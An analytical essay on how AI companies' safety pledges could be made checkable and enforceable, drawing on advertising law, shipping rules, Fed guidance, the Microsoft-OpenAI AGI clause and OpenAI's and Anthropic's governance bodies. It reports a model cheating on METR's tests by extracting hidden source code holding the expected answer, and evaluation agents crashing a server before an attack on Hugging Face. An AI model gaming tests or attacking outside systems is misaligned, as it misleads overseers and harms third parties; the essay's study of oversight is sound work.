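Advertising law treats vague boasts, which lawyers call puffery, even more leniently. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was, by itself, an opinion that no reasonable customer would rely on. A company that says it is building AI "for everyone" could make a similar defence, but that defence would not cover a false claim that an outside laboratory had tested its model. The law therefore gives advertisers a reason to prefer claims that nobody can check.

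The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices without proving that a contract exists. It asks whether a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2011, it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

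Facebook paid the penalty for violating the order, which is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. The agency can also enforce promises about a product more easily than promises about the future of humanity. If a chatbot company falsely advertised that it deleted conversations after 30 days, the FTC could show that customers cared and that the claim was untrue. It would struggle more to show that people subscribed because the company had promised to give up control of its most advanced system one day.

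### The founding promises in court

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding promises in *Musk v. OpenAI*. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the company's restructuring while the case continued. Musk relied heavily on emails and other communications from OpenAI's early years, and the judge considered it a toss-up whether these created a binding obligation.

The verdict in the 2026 trial gives companies little guidance on how firmly they can promise to benefit humanity, because the jury found that Musk had filed his breach claims too late.

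Few other people could have brought such a case. The public usually can't sue a charity for departing from its purpose; only state attorneys general can. Those of California and Delaware chose to negotiate conditions for OpenAI's restructuring. Musk's lawsuit did at least produce sworn testimony about things outsiders could not have learned from OpenAI's pledges, including how its safety committee had used its powers.

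When a promise is vague, it can be hard to tell when the time limit for suing over it starts. The limit often runs from when the person suing learned of the breach or should have learned of it. OpenAI rewrote its mission in stages over several years. It might have answered an early lawsuit by saying that it was still pursuing the same goal and had broken no promise. It might have answered a later one by saying that the suit came too late because the warning signs had been there for years. If OpenAI had promised to do something specific by a fixed date, both sides would have known when the time limit started.

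## Measurable triggers

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for a pledge, but most AI pledges depend on events with no set date, such as a model becoming dangerous. Developers and governments can still define such an event in measurable terms. How much this constrains them depends on who measures it and how close the event is.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, argued for measurable triggers in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

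People can support a commitment with a measurable trigger without agreeing on how soon AI will be dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous models next year will expect strong protections by then, while a sceptic will expect the company to pay for some tests and little else. The trigger also makes it clear what testers should look for, and the company can work out when it will need more security staff.

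In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. In his notes, the novice has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and the model crosses the tripwire if it gives the novice, for instance, more than a 10 per cent chance of success. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage the weapon must be able to do.

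The ideal test would be to ask novices to build the weapon with the model's help, but nobody can allow that. Testers could instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with a less dangerous microbe, or just ask the model questions about biology. A model that answers badly would probably make a poor adviser, so a developer can rule it out as a danger with little effort. But a model that answers well might still be a poor adviser, and the developer then needs a harder test or has to make a judgement.

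Even the laboratory test could leave doubt. If a model gives each novice exactly a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, all 20 novices in a group will fail about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). To get that below 5 per cent, the developer needs 29 volunteers, each of whom might work for months.

Karnofsky accepts that developers will probably never be able to completely rule out that a model has crossed a tripwire. He recommends a buffer, so that the protections are required once tests suggest the tripwire is near. This is sensible, but the developer still decides what counts as near and may resolve similar doubts in opposite ways, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

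Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for developers when a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies on a similar idea. He never expected voluntary commitments to be enough, and thought regulators would eventually have to enforce them.

### Oil at sea and equipment in port

Shipping is a useful comparison because governments tried two measurable conditions on the industry under one treaty. After delivering their cargo, oil tankers used to wash some of their tanks with seawater and fill others with it as ballast. About 0.4 per cent of the cargo stayed stuck to the tanks, which came to 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Captains pumped this oil into the sea because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it.

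*International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes both parts of the MARPOL treaty. One part limits what captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of a coast, the water must show no visible trace of oil. Farther out, a ship may release at most 60 litres per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity over a whole voyage. Under these limits, the average tanker could discharge less than 7 of its 400 tons.

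The other part requires large tankers built after 1982 to have separate tanks for ballast water, which keep it away from the oil, and a system that washes the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of seawater.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that tanker owners complied with the equipment rules far more than captains complied with the discharge limits. Shipping companies had strong financial reasons to violate both, and both applied to the same countries in the same years, so Mitchell attributes the difference to the design of the rules. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the equipment, and the authorities could detain a ship that didn't. The required separate ballast tanks also prevented much of the pollution directly, so the equipment rules didn't rely only on the threat of punishment.

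Enforcing the 60-litre limit, by contrast, required a plane or naval patrol to detect the discharge at sea, and then only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. The limit was about as precise as a rule can be, so better wording wouldn't have helped. In the earlier model's terms, the probability q that observers recognize a breach stayed low because they rarely saw the discharges.

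A conference paper by Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, supports this. After more than fifteen years of failed policies, the United States pushed for a much stronger system. Mitchell writes that the new system had "no more specific rules" but covered more and gave more power to countries that wanted change.

Oil and shipping companies had preferred the discharge limits. Separate ballast tanks cost about $5 million per ship, and in theory the limits would protect the sea just as well for less. AI developers can make the same argument for promising a result and choosing how to achieve it. This approach may well be cheaper, but outsiders then have to check the results.

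A promise that a company's AI agents will never break into other people's computers resembles a discharge limit, since outsiders learn that it was broken only if someone catches a break-in. A promise to train agents only on machines with no internet connection is more like an equipment rule, because an inspector could check the machines before training starts, and the missing connection would prevent many break-ins.

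Equipment can still fail to produce the intended result. *Bulk Carrier Operator, Chief Engineer Caught Dumping Oily Bilge Water at Sea* (Schuler, 2022) reports that a cargo ship's operator and chief engineer admitted that the ship had dumped oily water without running it through the required equipment, and that its records hid this. Wei Chen and co-authors complain that, under rules meant to stop ships from spreading harmful species in ballast water, regulators check certificates for treatment systems instead of the water that ships discharge. An AI company could similarly install an approved monitoring system and ignore its alerts.

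### The Federal Reserve's 6.5 per cent

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2012), announced in December of that year that it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent. Inflation forecasts for one to two years ahead also had to stay at or below 2.5 per cent, and people's longer-term inflation expectations had to remain stable. The bank hedged by writing that it "currently anticipates" this policy and would consider "other information".

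By March 2014, unemployment had fallen to 6.7 per cent, and the Fed expected it to reach between 6.1 and 6.3 per cent by the end of the year. According to CBS News' *Yellen*, the Fed could keep its guidance, lower its unemployment threshold or switch to qualitative measures. It dropped the threshold and promised instead to assess "a wide range of information" (Federal Reserve, 2014). It also said that rates would probably stay low for "a considerable time" after it stopped buying bonds. The Fed said its intentions hadn't changed.

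CNNMoney (2014) explained the change by saying that the old guidance left little "wiggle room". Janet Yellen, then Fed chair, gave a different reason in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen’s Press Conference* (2014). She said the commitment was easy to make when unemployment was above 6.5 per cent, because the committee knew that the economy was far from full employment. Below that level, she said, the public would want to know how the Fed would decide, and no single statistic could settle that decision.

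Yellen's account fits the Fed's wording better. The Fed had said only when it would not raise rates, so a fall in unemployment below 6.5 per cent would have allowed an increase but not required one. It had also announced in December 2013 that it would probably wait until unemployment was "well past" the threshold. The Fed kept rates near zero for as long as the threshold was in force, so it did not break its pledge.

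Still, the Fed used the number as a guide while the decision was easy and dropped it as the decision became hard. An AI company gives up almost nothing by setting a danger threshold far above what its current models can do. Outsiders learn much more about the company's sincerity from whether it keeps the threshold when a model gets close.

Replacing the number also caused problems. One committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the statement because he thought the new wording weakened the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 per cent. At the press conference that day, a reporter asked how long a "considerable" time was. Yellen, the Fed's chair, said the term was hard to define, then guessed "around six months".

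### AGI in a contract

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Companies could disagree about whether a system does "most" such work. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test instead. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies hadn't published the agreement, and the report relied on documents that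 OpenAI had given to investors.

The profit test was about money instead of intelligence, but it still required judgement. A system only had to be capable of generating the profits, so somebody had to forecast whether it could, as with the Charter's trigger for helping a rival. Profits could also be a misleading measure of ability. A popular video app could earn $100 billion without outperforming humans at much, while a system that could do most jobs might earn less if competitors drove its price down.

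In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products now ran through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so less depended on the definition of AGI than before.

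The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to save a lot of money by declaring AGI. Microsoft's announcement didn't name the panel's members or give a test for them to apply. The panel would also act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. That was reasonable in this contract, since OpenAI had a motive to make the declaration, but the maker of a public pledge usually gains by staying silent.

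In February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, they rewrote the deal. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would pay the revenue share through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

Microsoft praised the new deal for its "greater predictability". The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its products through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that the clause was unworkable. Still, their choice of two dates and a cap is notable because both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars were at stake.

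### Three scores for one model

A numerical trigger can fail even when independent testers do the measuring. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such cases, and its estimate depended heavily on the choice. The last column below applies an invented pledge to pause at a time horizon of 24 hours:

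| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Pause due at 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Yes |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, partly because it has too few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are meant to take 16 hours or more.

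The standard method is a reasonable measure of honest work, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. It is less suitable for a danger threshold, because a model that cheats more will appear less capable, even though skill at getting around restrictions may be what people are worried about. A company with a 24-hour pledge could cite the 11.3 hours, point out that the figure came from the testers' own standard method, and continue as before.

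In the end, METR relied on judgement. It considered other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That may well be right, but a company using the number to avoid judgement would have needed judgement anyway.

A developer could limit its own discretion by stating in advance which scoring method it will use, or by promising to act on the highest estimate. The second promise would have forced it to pause over a model that METR considered unexceptional. Developers would understandably object, but measurements are often uncertain, so a pledge that exempts developers whenever they are uncertain would often not apply.

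OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's report, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR for the evaluation. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A company with that right could influence whether outsiders learned that its trigger had been met.

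### Counting computation

Some rules use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of test results. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and it is the same whether or not the model cheats on tests. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the values it learns) by the tokens (pieces of text) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over California's threshold. If the developer stops at 16 trillion tokens, the total is 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and the developer avoids the rule with a slightly worse model.

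A developer can get around a limit on training compute in subtler ways, such as letting a finished model work longer on each question or training a small model on the answers of a large one. Either method can produce a more capable system than one would expect from its training compute.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many. The threshold would then miss models it was meant to cover. Conversely, cheaper chips could bring many ordinary models above the threshold, and their developers would have to follow rules written for a few exceptional ones.

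Microsoft and OpenAI's 2025 agreement used compute thresholds for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI. The companies didn't publish the figures. Microsoft said only that they were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models "today" (October 2025). Computing on that scale could become routine within a few years.

Compute is a better trigger for testing a model than for pausing its development. If the compute threshold is somewhat wrong, a company tests a harmless model or has to catch a dangerous one by other means. A pledge to pause needs better evidence because a mistake has much more serious consequences.

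### Profits as a trigger

Money is easier to count than danger, which helps with promises to share benefits. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies commit early to donating part of any extremely large future profits. What a company owes depends on its profits as a share of world output, and works like income tax, with a higher rate on each slice:

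| Profits as a share of world output | Share of that slice to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1 per cent of world output. It pays 1 per cent of profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

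Tying the amount to world output keeps the clause up to date as the economy grows. A company that earned $200 billion in a world economy of $110 trillion would owe only $900 million, because the clause is meant for profits so large that no company could earn them without an AI breakthrough.

The trigger also uses figures that people collect anyway. Companies report profits to shareholders and tax authorities, and economists estimate world output. The tanker equipment rules had a similar advantage because governments could build on existing arrangements to enforce them.

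O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign while huge profits are still unlikely. They calculate that a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing that $488 billion every year would face an expected cost of $649 million in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected cost would be above $32 billion by the same method, and directors would find it much harder to agree.

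In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) modelled competing AI developers and found that they often benefit from joining a windfall clause. Firms in the model rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. This is encouraging, but real companies abandoned several of their AI pledges once those became burdensome, so the clause would be safer as an enforceable contract.

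A company could evade even this trigger, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and strategic accounting. If the company in their example moved $2.32 trillion of its profits to a sister company that had never signed, it would owe $24.12 billion instead of $488.12 billion. The clause would have to cover affiliated companies and future owners. It would also have to specify who receives the money, which the proposal leaves for later work.

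### Redrafting "once it is safe"

The invented pledge promises to let humanity decide how a technology is used "once it is safe". Its maker could replace those four words with something like this:

> "We will treat this system as safe once two outside laboratories, each with full access, have made 1,000 attempts to get its help with a weapon that could kill more than 50 people, and neither has succeeded more than once. We will also treat it as safe once we have sold access to it, or used it in our own research, for twelve months."

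The first sentence gives outsiders a number to check. The second stops the company from profiting from a system for years while claiming the system is too dangerous for anyone else to make decisions about. The company can't avoid this condition by refusing to run tests, because it would then have to stop using the system.

The pledge is to share decisions about the system, which doesn't require giving everyone a copy. If a developer objects that the system may be safe under its control but dangerous under other people's, the people deciding could leave the system with the developer. They might still decide badly, and no test of the model can rule that out.

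The new wording leaves the company much discretion. The company chose the numbers, and one success in 1,000 attempts is consistent with a true rate of nearly five in 1,000. It also chose which danger to test for, so a system excellent at breaking into banks could pass. It could retrain the system every eleven months and claim each time that the result was a new system with a new twelve-month period. Only insiders would know how long the company had used the system for research, although customers would know how long it had been selling access.

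The company also picks the two laboratories and decides when to give them access. If a tester gets the model to recommend a chemistry textbook, the laboratory may count that as help with a weapon while the company counts it as help with chemistry. The pledge doesn't specify which interpretation applies.

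## Named bodies that judge compliance

A laboratory and a developer may disagree about whether a model has helped with a weapon or with chemistry, and a pledge can name in advance who will decide. This reduces the developer's discretion only if the judge is independent of the developer, can find out what happened, has enough staff to understand it, can stop the developer from going ahead, and doesn't risk losing the job by doing so.

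### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI has an unusually detailed arrangement because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on it. In October 2025, they let the company restructure in return for 20 concessions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company that runs the business. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety at both.

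The committee can require the company to take measures to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. In most of the 2025 frameworks, by contrast, the people who decided on a release also ran the company.

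The committee's power over training is less clear. Its remit covers how OpenAI develops and deploys models, but the strongest measure the memorandum mentions is halting a release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during testing, when there was no release to halt.

The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman was also on the committee when OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment to the board in 2024, but he left the committee that September. Coggins and colleagues were therefore wrong to believe that he still co-led it in 2025.

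In safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Few companies accept such a restriction, but it limits the reasons directors may act on more than the decisions they can reach. If a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales, a director couldn't oppose it on the stockholders' behalf. But she could argue that the money would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would win the customers, because both arguments are about the mission. Outsiders would have trouble proving that her actual concern was the share price.

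### Two requested delays

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had "sort of formally requested" two delays and met no resistance. He added that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review.

This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance may mean the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. The evidence would be much stronger if the committee refused to let OpenAI release a model that a competitor had already matched.

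According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the Hugging Face attack followed within the week. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

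The chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information its board receives. This doesn't help him if executives don't tell the board about a problem. The Foundation can also ask for access to research and employees, but it has to know what to ask for.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

Kolter was at first the only OpenAI Foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board. Under the memorandum, OpenAI had a year to find a second such director. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

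The agreements' other recurring duties are harder to check:

| Duty | When | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Within a year, by 28 October 2026 | Christiano, appointed on 9 September |
| Public report on the company's progress toward its mission | At least once a year | None by September 2026 |
| Training in their separate duties for directors on both boards | Every year | No public confirmation |
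| Meetings with California's attorney general | Quarterly for the company, twice a year for the Foundation | Nothing about their timing or content |
| Notice before the Foundation consents to a change of mission or control | 21 days | No known occasion for it |

It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the annual report since September. Not For Private Gain expected it soon after the restructuring's first anniversary, in late October. But the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" and sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first full year must wait until some time after that year ends. The duty to appoint a director had a clearer deadline, and OpenAI met it seven weeks early.

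*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, describes Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum. The appointment satisfied the agreement's wording but did little to separate the boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both, so Kolter and Christiano would need support from four of those nine to win a vote of the full Foundation board.

Even a completely separate Foundation would have a financial interest. A safety decision that cut the company's value by 5 per cent would take about $10 billion off the Foundation's stake of close to $200 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) adds that the Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The critics worry that this gives it a reason to favour speed. However, the Foundation would spend the money on charity,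 and its directors don't personally own the stake.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people and resources it "reasonably requires", and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. *OpenAI Report Card* overstates this when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. The Foundation has a strong right to these resources, but the board has to use it. In court, the board's chair, Bret Taylor, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

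OpenAI also hasn't published a definition of "safety and security", although the committee's approval right and the duty to consider only the mission both depend on it. The memorandum includes the committee's own decisions in the term, so the committee may be able to bring a matter within the rule by acting on it. But the company could treat a military contract, or a decision to restart an evaluation, as ordinary business and never send it to the committee. Neither the contract that sets out the approval right nor the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers is public.

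Kolter's position isn't very secure either. The memorandum made him chair when the restructuring took effect, but it doesn't guarantee that he will stay chair. The Foundation's board could presumably replace him. The board must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but it doesn't need the attorney general's consent. Taking away the committee's power to halt releases would break the agreement.

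### Someone who can sue

Unlike a public pledge, this agreement has a second party, the attorney general. OpenAI can't end it without his consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

A year later Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he alleged on 16 November that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The lawsuit relies on a state law against unfair and fraudulent business practices. A court may reject the allegations. Bonta has lawyers, can demand documents and doesn't owe his job to OpenAI. But he sued four months after the attack, while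 the safety committee could in principle have acted before it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, holds one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's board, but it generally doesn't rule on particular models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to choose directors willing to do so. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can also stop company decisions.

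Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company than OpenAI's Foundation is from OpenAI. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the intended number of trustees at five. The global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah chairs the Trust, and Anthropic has announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, is also a trustee. In October 2026, Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* reported the latest addition.

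An empty board seat can weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, found that on 7 October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and an investors' representative. If the board had split three to three, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote. The Trust could have prevented this by appointing a fourth director.

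The trust agreement isn't public. loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust, but outsiders can't check how large that majority must be. Trustees serve only one year at a time, though their fellow trustees decide whether they stay.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public complicates matters further. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The seven founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which protects the founders as well as shielding the company from impatient investors.

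Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' interests against the company's public purpose, even on safety questions. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on those questions, so their duty is stricter, but the people who choose Anthropic's directors are more independent. Neither arrangement forces a company to keep a pledge it can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though the Trust was already in place.

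*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal structure. Kolter's two delays suggest that this conclusion is slightly too strong. But they were only delays, and Lévesque is right that all three companies need enormous sums from investors.

### Evaluators inside the company

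In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also let outside evaluators work inside the company.

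Such access could solve the committee's information problem, because evaluators could notice a warning before any executive decided whether to report it. But a researcher on the training team sees far more than an employee in marketing, so the promise should list the systems and meetings open to evaluators. Rubio-Licht doesn't mention a starting date or any evaluator that either company had chosen by mid-September.

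Evaluators could also find problems they have no power to fix. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during their pilot review, but OpenAI resumed training before they had verified the repairs. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants common measurement standards, ways to report failures to outsiders and a duty to fix them.

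OpenAI supports the FRONTIER act, a proposal in Congress to require embedded evaluators. Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails an evaluation should have to fix its model or keep it off the market. An evaluator that can't force either outcome could still be useful if it is free to publish its findings. If the company can veto those findings, as OpenAI could with some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator is closer to a consultant.

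### When finance ministers judged each other

Named bodies have judged European governments' compliance for much longer. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, a country's budget deficit was supposed to stay below 3 per cent of GDP. The European Commission monitored the figures and recommended action, but the countries' finance ministers decided whether to take it.

By 2003, France and Germany had exceeded the limit, and nobody disputed the numbers. The Commission recommended moving each country to the last step before possible fines. On 25 November, the ministers declined and put the procedure on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Other ministers also had reason to be lenient, since their countries might need the same favour later.

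The Commission went to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004, the court annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the procedure, because the rules didn't allow them to invent an alternative. But it didn't require the ministers to vote for the Commission's recommendations. The following year, the governments rewrote the pact with longer deadlines and more exceptions.

The 3 per cent limit was precise, public and easy to check, so the probability q that observers recognized a breach was close to one. The penalty failed because those who made the promise had to impose it on each other. AI companies that agree to meet and set their own standards, as they did in the White House accord, could have much the same problem.

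Reforms in 2011 gave the Commission more influence by making any fine it proposes for a euro country take effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. Yet in 2016, when Spain and Portugal had failed to reduce their deficits as required, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed. This may have been sensible, since both countries had just been through a severe recession, but it also shows that a formally independent judge may be reluctant to confront a government.

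### Do independent fiscal councils help?

Many countries now have a fiscal council, an independent body that checks the government's budget forecasts or its compliance with budget rules. These councils can rarely block a budget and rely mostly on publicity.

Official forecasts need checking. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) studied 33 countries and found that governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2 per cent of GDP one year ahead, 0.8 per cent two years ahead and 1.5 per cent three years ahead. In a $4 trillion economy, an error of 1.5 per cent is $60 billion in a single year's budget balance.

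Chile did better. Its budget rule depends on the long-run price of copper and on how fast the economy can grow, and panels of outside experts estimate both. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts weren't too optimistic, even in booms. The government still writes the budget, but it can't pick a copper price that suits it. Similarly, an AI company could still decide whether to release a model while outsiders score the model's dangerous capabilities.

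Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) found that euro countries already over the 3 per cent limit were especially likely to forecast a rapid recovery that didn't happen. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provided the forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) likewise linked fiscal councils to more accurate forecasts and better compliance with budget rules.

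Debrun and Tidiane Kinda (2014) found that having a fiscal council wasn't in itself associated with healthier budgets, but that councils with features such as legal independence, a role in forecasting and a strong media presence were associated with better results.

All of this evidence has a selection problem, because careful governments may be more likely to create strong councils. Suppose ten careful countries comply with their budget rules in 70 per cent of years and ten careless ones in 30 per cent, and councils have no effect. If eight of the careful countries and two of the careless ones have a council, countries with councils will comply in 62 per cent of years and the others in 38 per cent. A researcher could wrongly attribute the 24-point difference to the councils.

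Researchers can compare the same country before and after it creates a fiscal council, but governments often create one during a crisis, when they are cutting deficits anyway. From 2013, EU law required euro countries to have an independent body monitor compliance with their budget rules, which left them less choice about whether to create one, though they still chose how strong to make it. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence for independent forecasts, but weaker evidence of how much a council changes what a determined government does.

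Hungary shows the danger of letting a government control a fiscal council's staff and budget. It set up a council with its own analysts in 2009. After the council criticized a new government's plans in 2010, the governing majority cut off its funds and its staff lost their jobs. The replacement later received a veto over the budget, a power that few fiscal councils have. But it had little analytical staff, and its three members included the heads of the central bank and the state audit office, so it was less likely to embarrass the government despite its greater formal power.

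### Redrafting "let humanity decide"

The invented pledge promises to "let humanity decide" how the company's system is used. Once the conditions for safety have been met, its maker could promise this instead:

> "A council of fifteen will decide who may use this system and for what. The national science academies of Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and Switzerland will each appoint three members for a single six-year term. Only a court may remove a member early, and only for misconduct. The council may inspect everything we hold about the system, and will hire its own staff with $50 million a year from an account we do not control. We will stop any use it forbids, and it may sue us if we do not."

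Fifteen people can't stand in for all of humanity, and nobody in the other 190 or so countries has a say in choosing them. The new wording at least makes this clear, so people can object to the choice of academies before the company has won anything. They could ask for more countries, or for members drawn by lot. Under the old wording, the company could have waited until the system existed and then picked whichever version of "humanity" suited it.

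The academies may also depend on their governments, which might press them to appoint loyal members. Single terms help a little, because members can't win reappointment by pleasing anyone. The company could try to influence members by promising them jobs, so the pledge should also forbid it to hire or pay them for several years after they leave.

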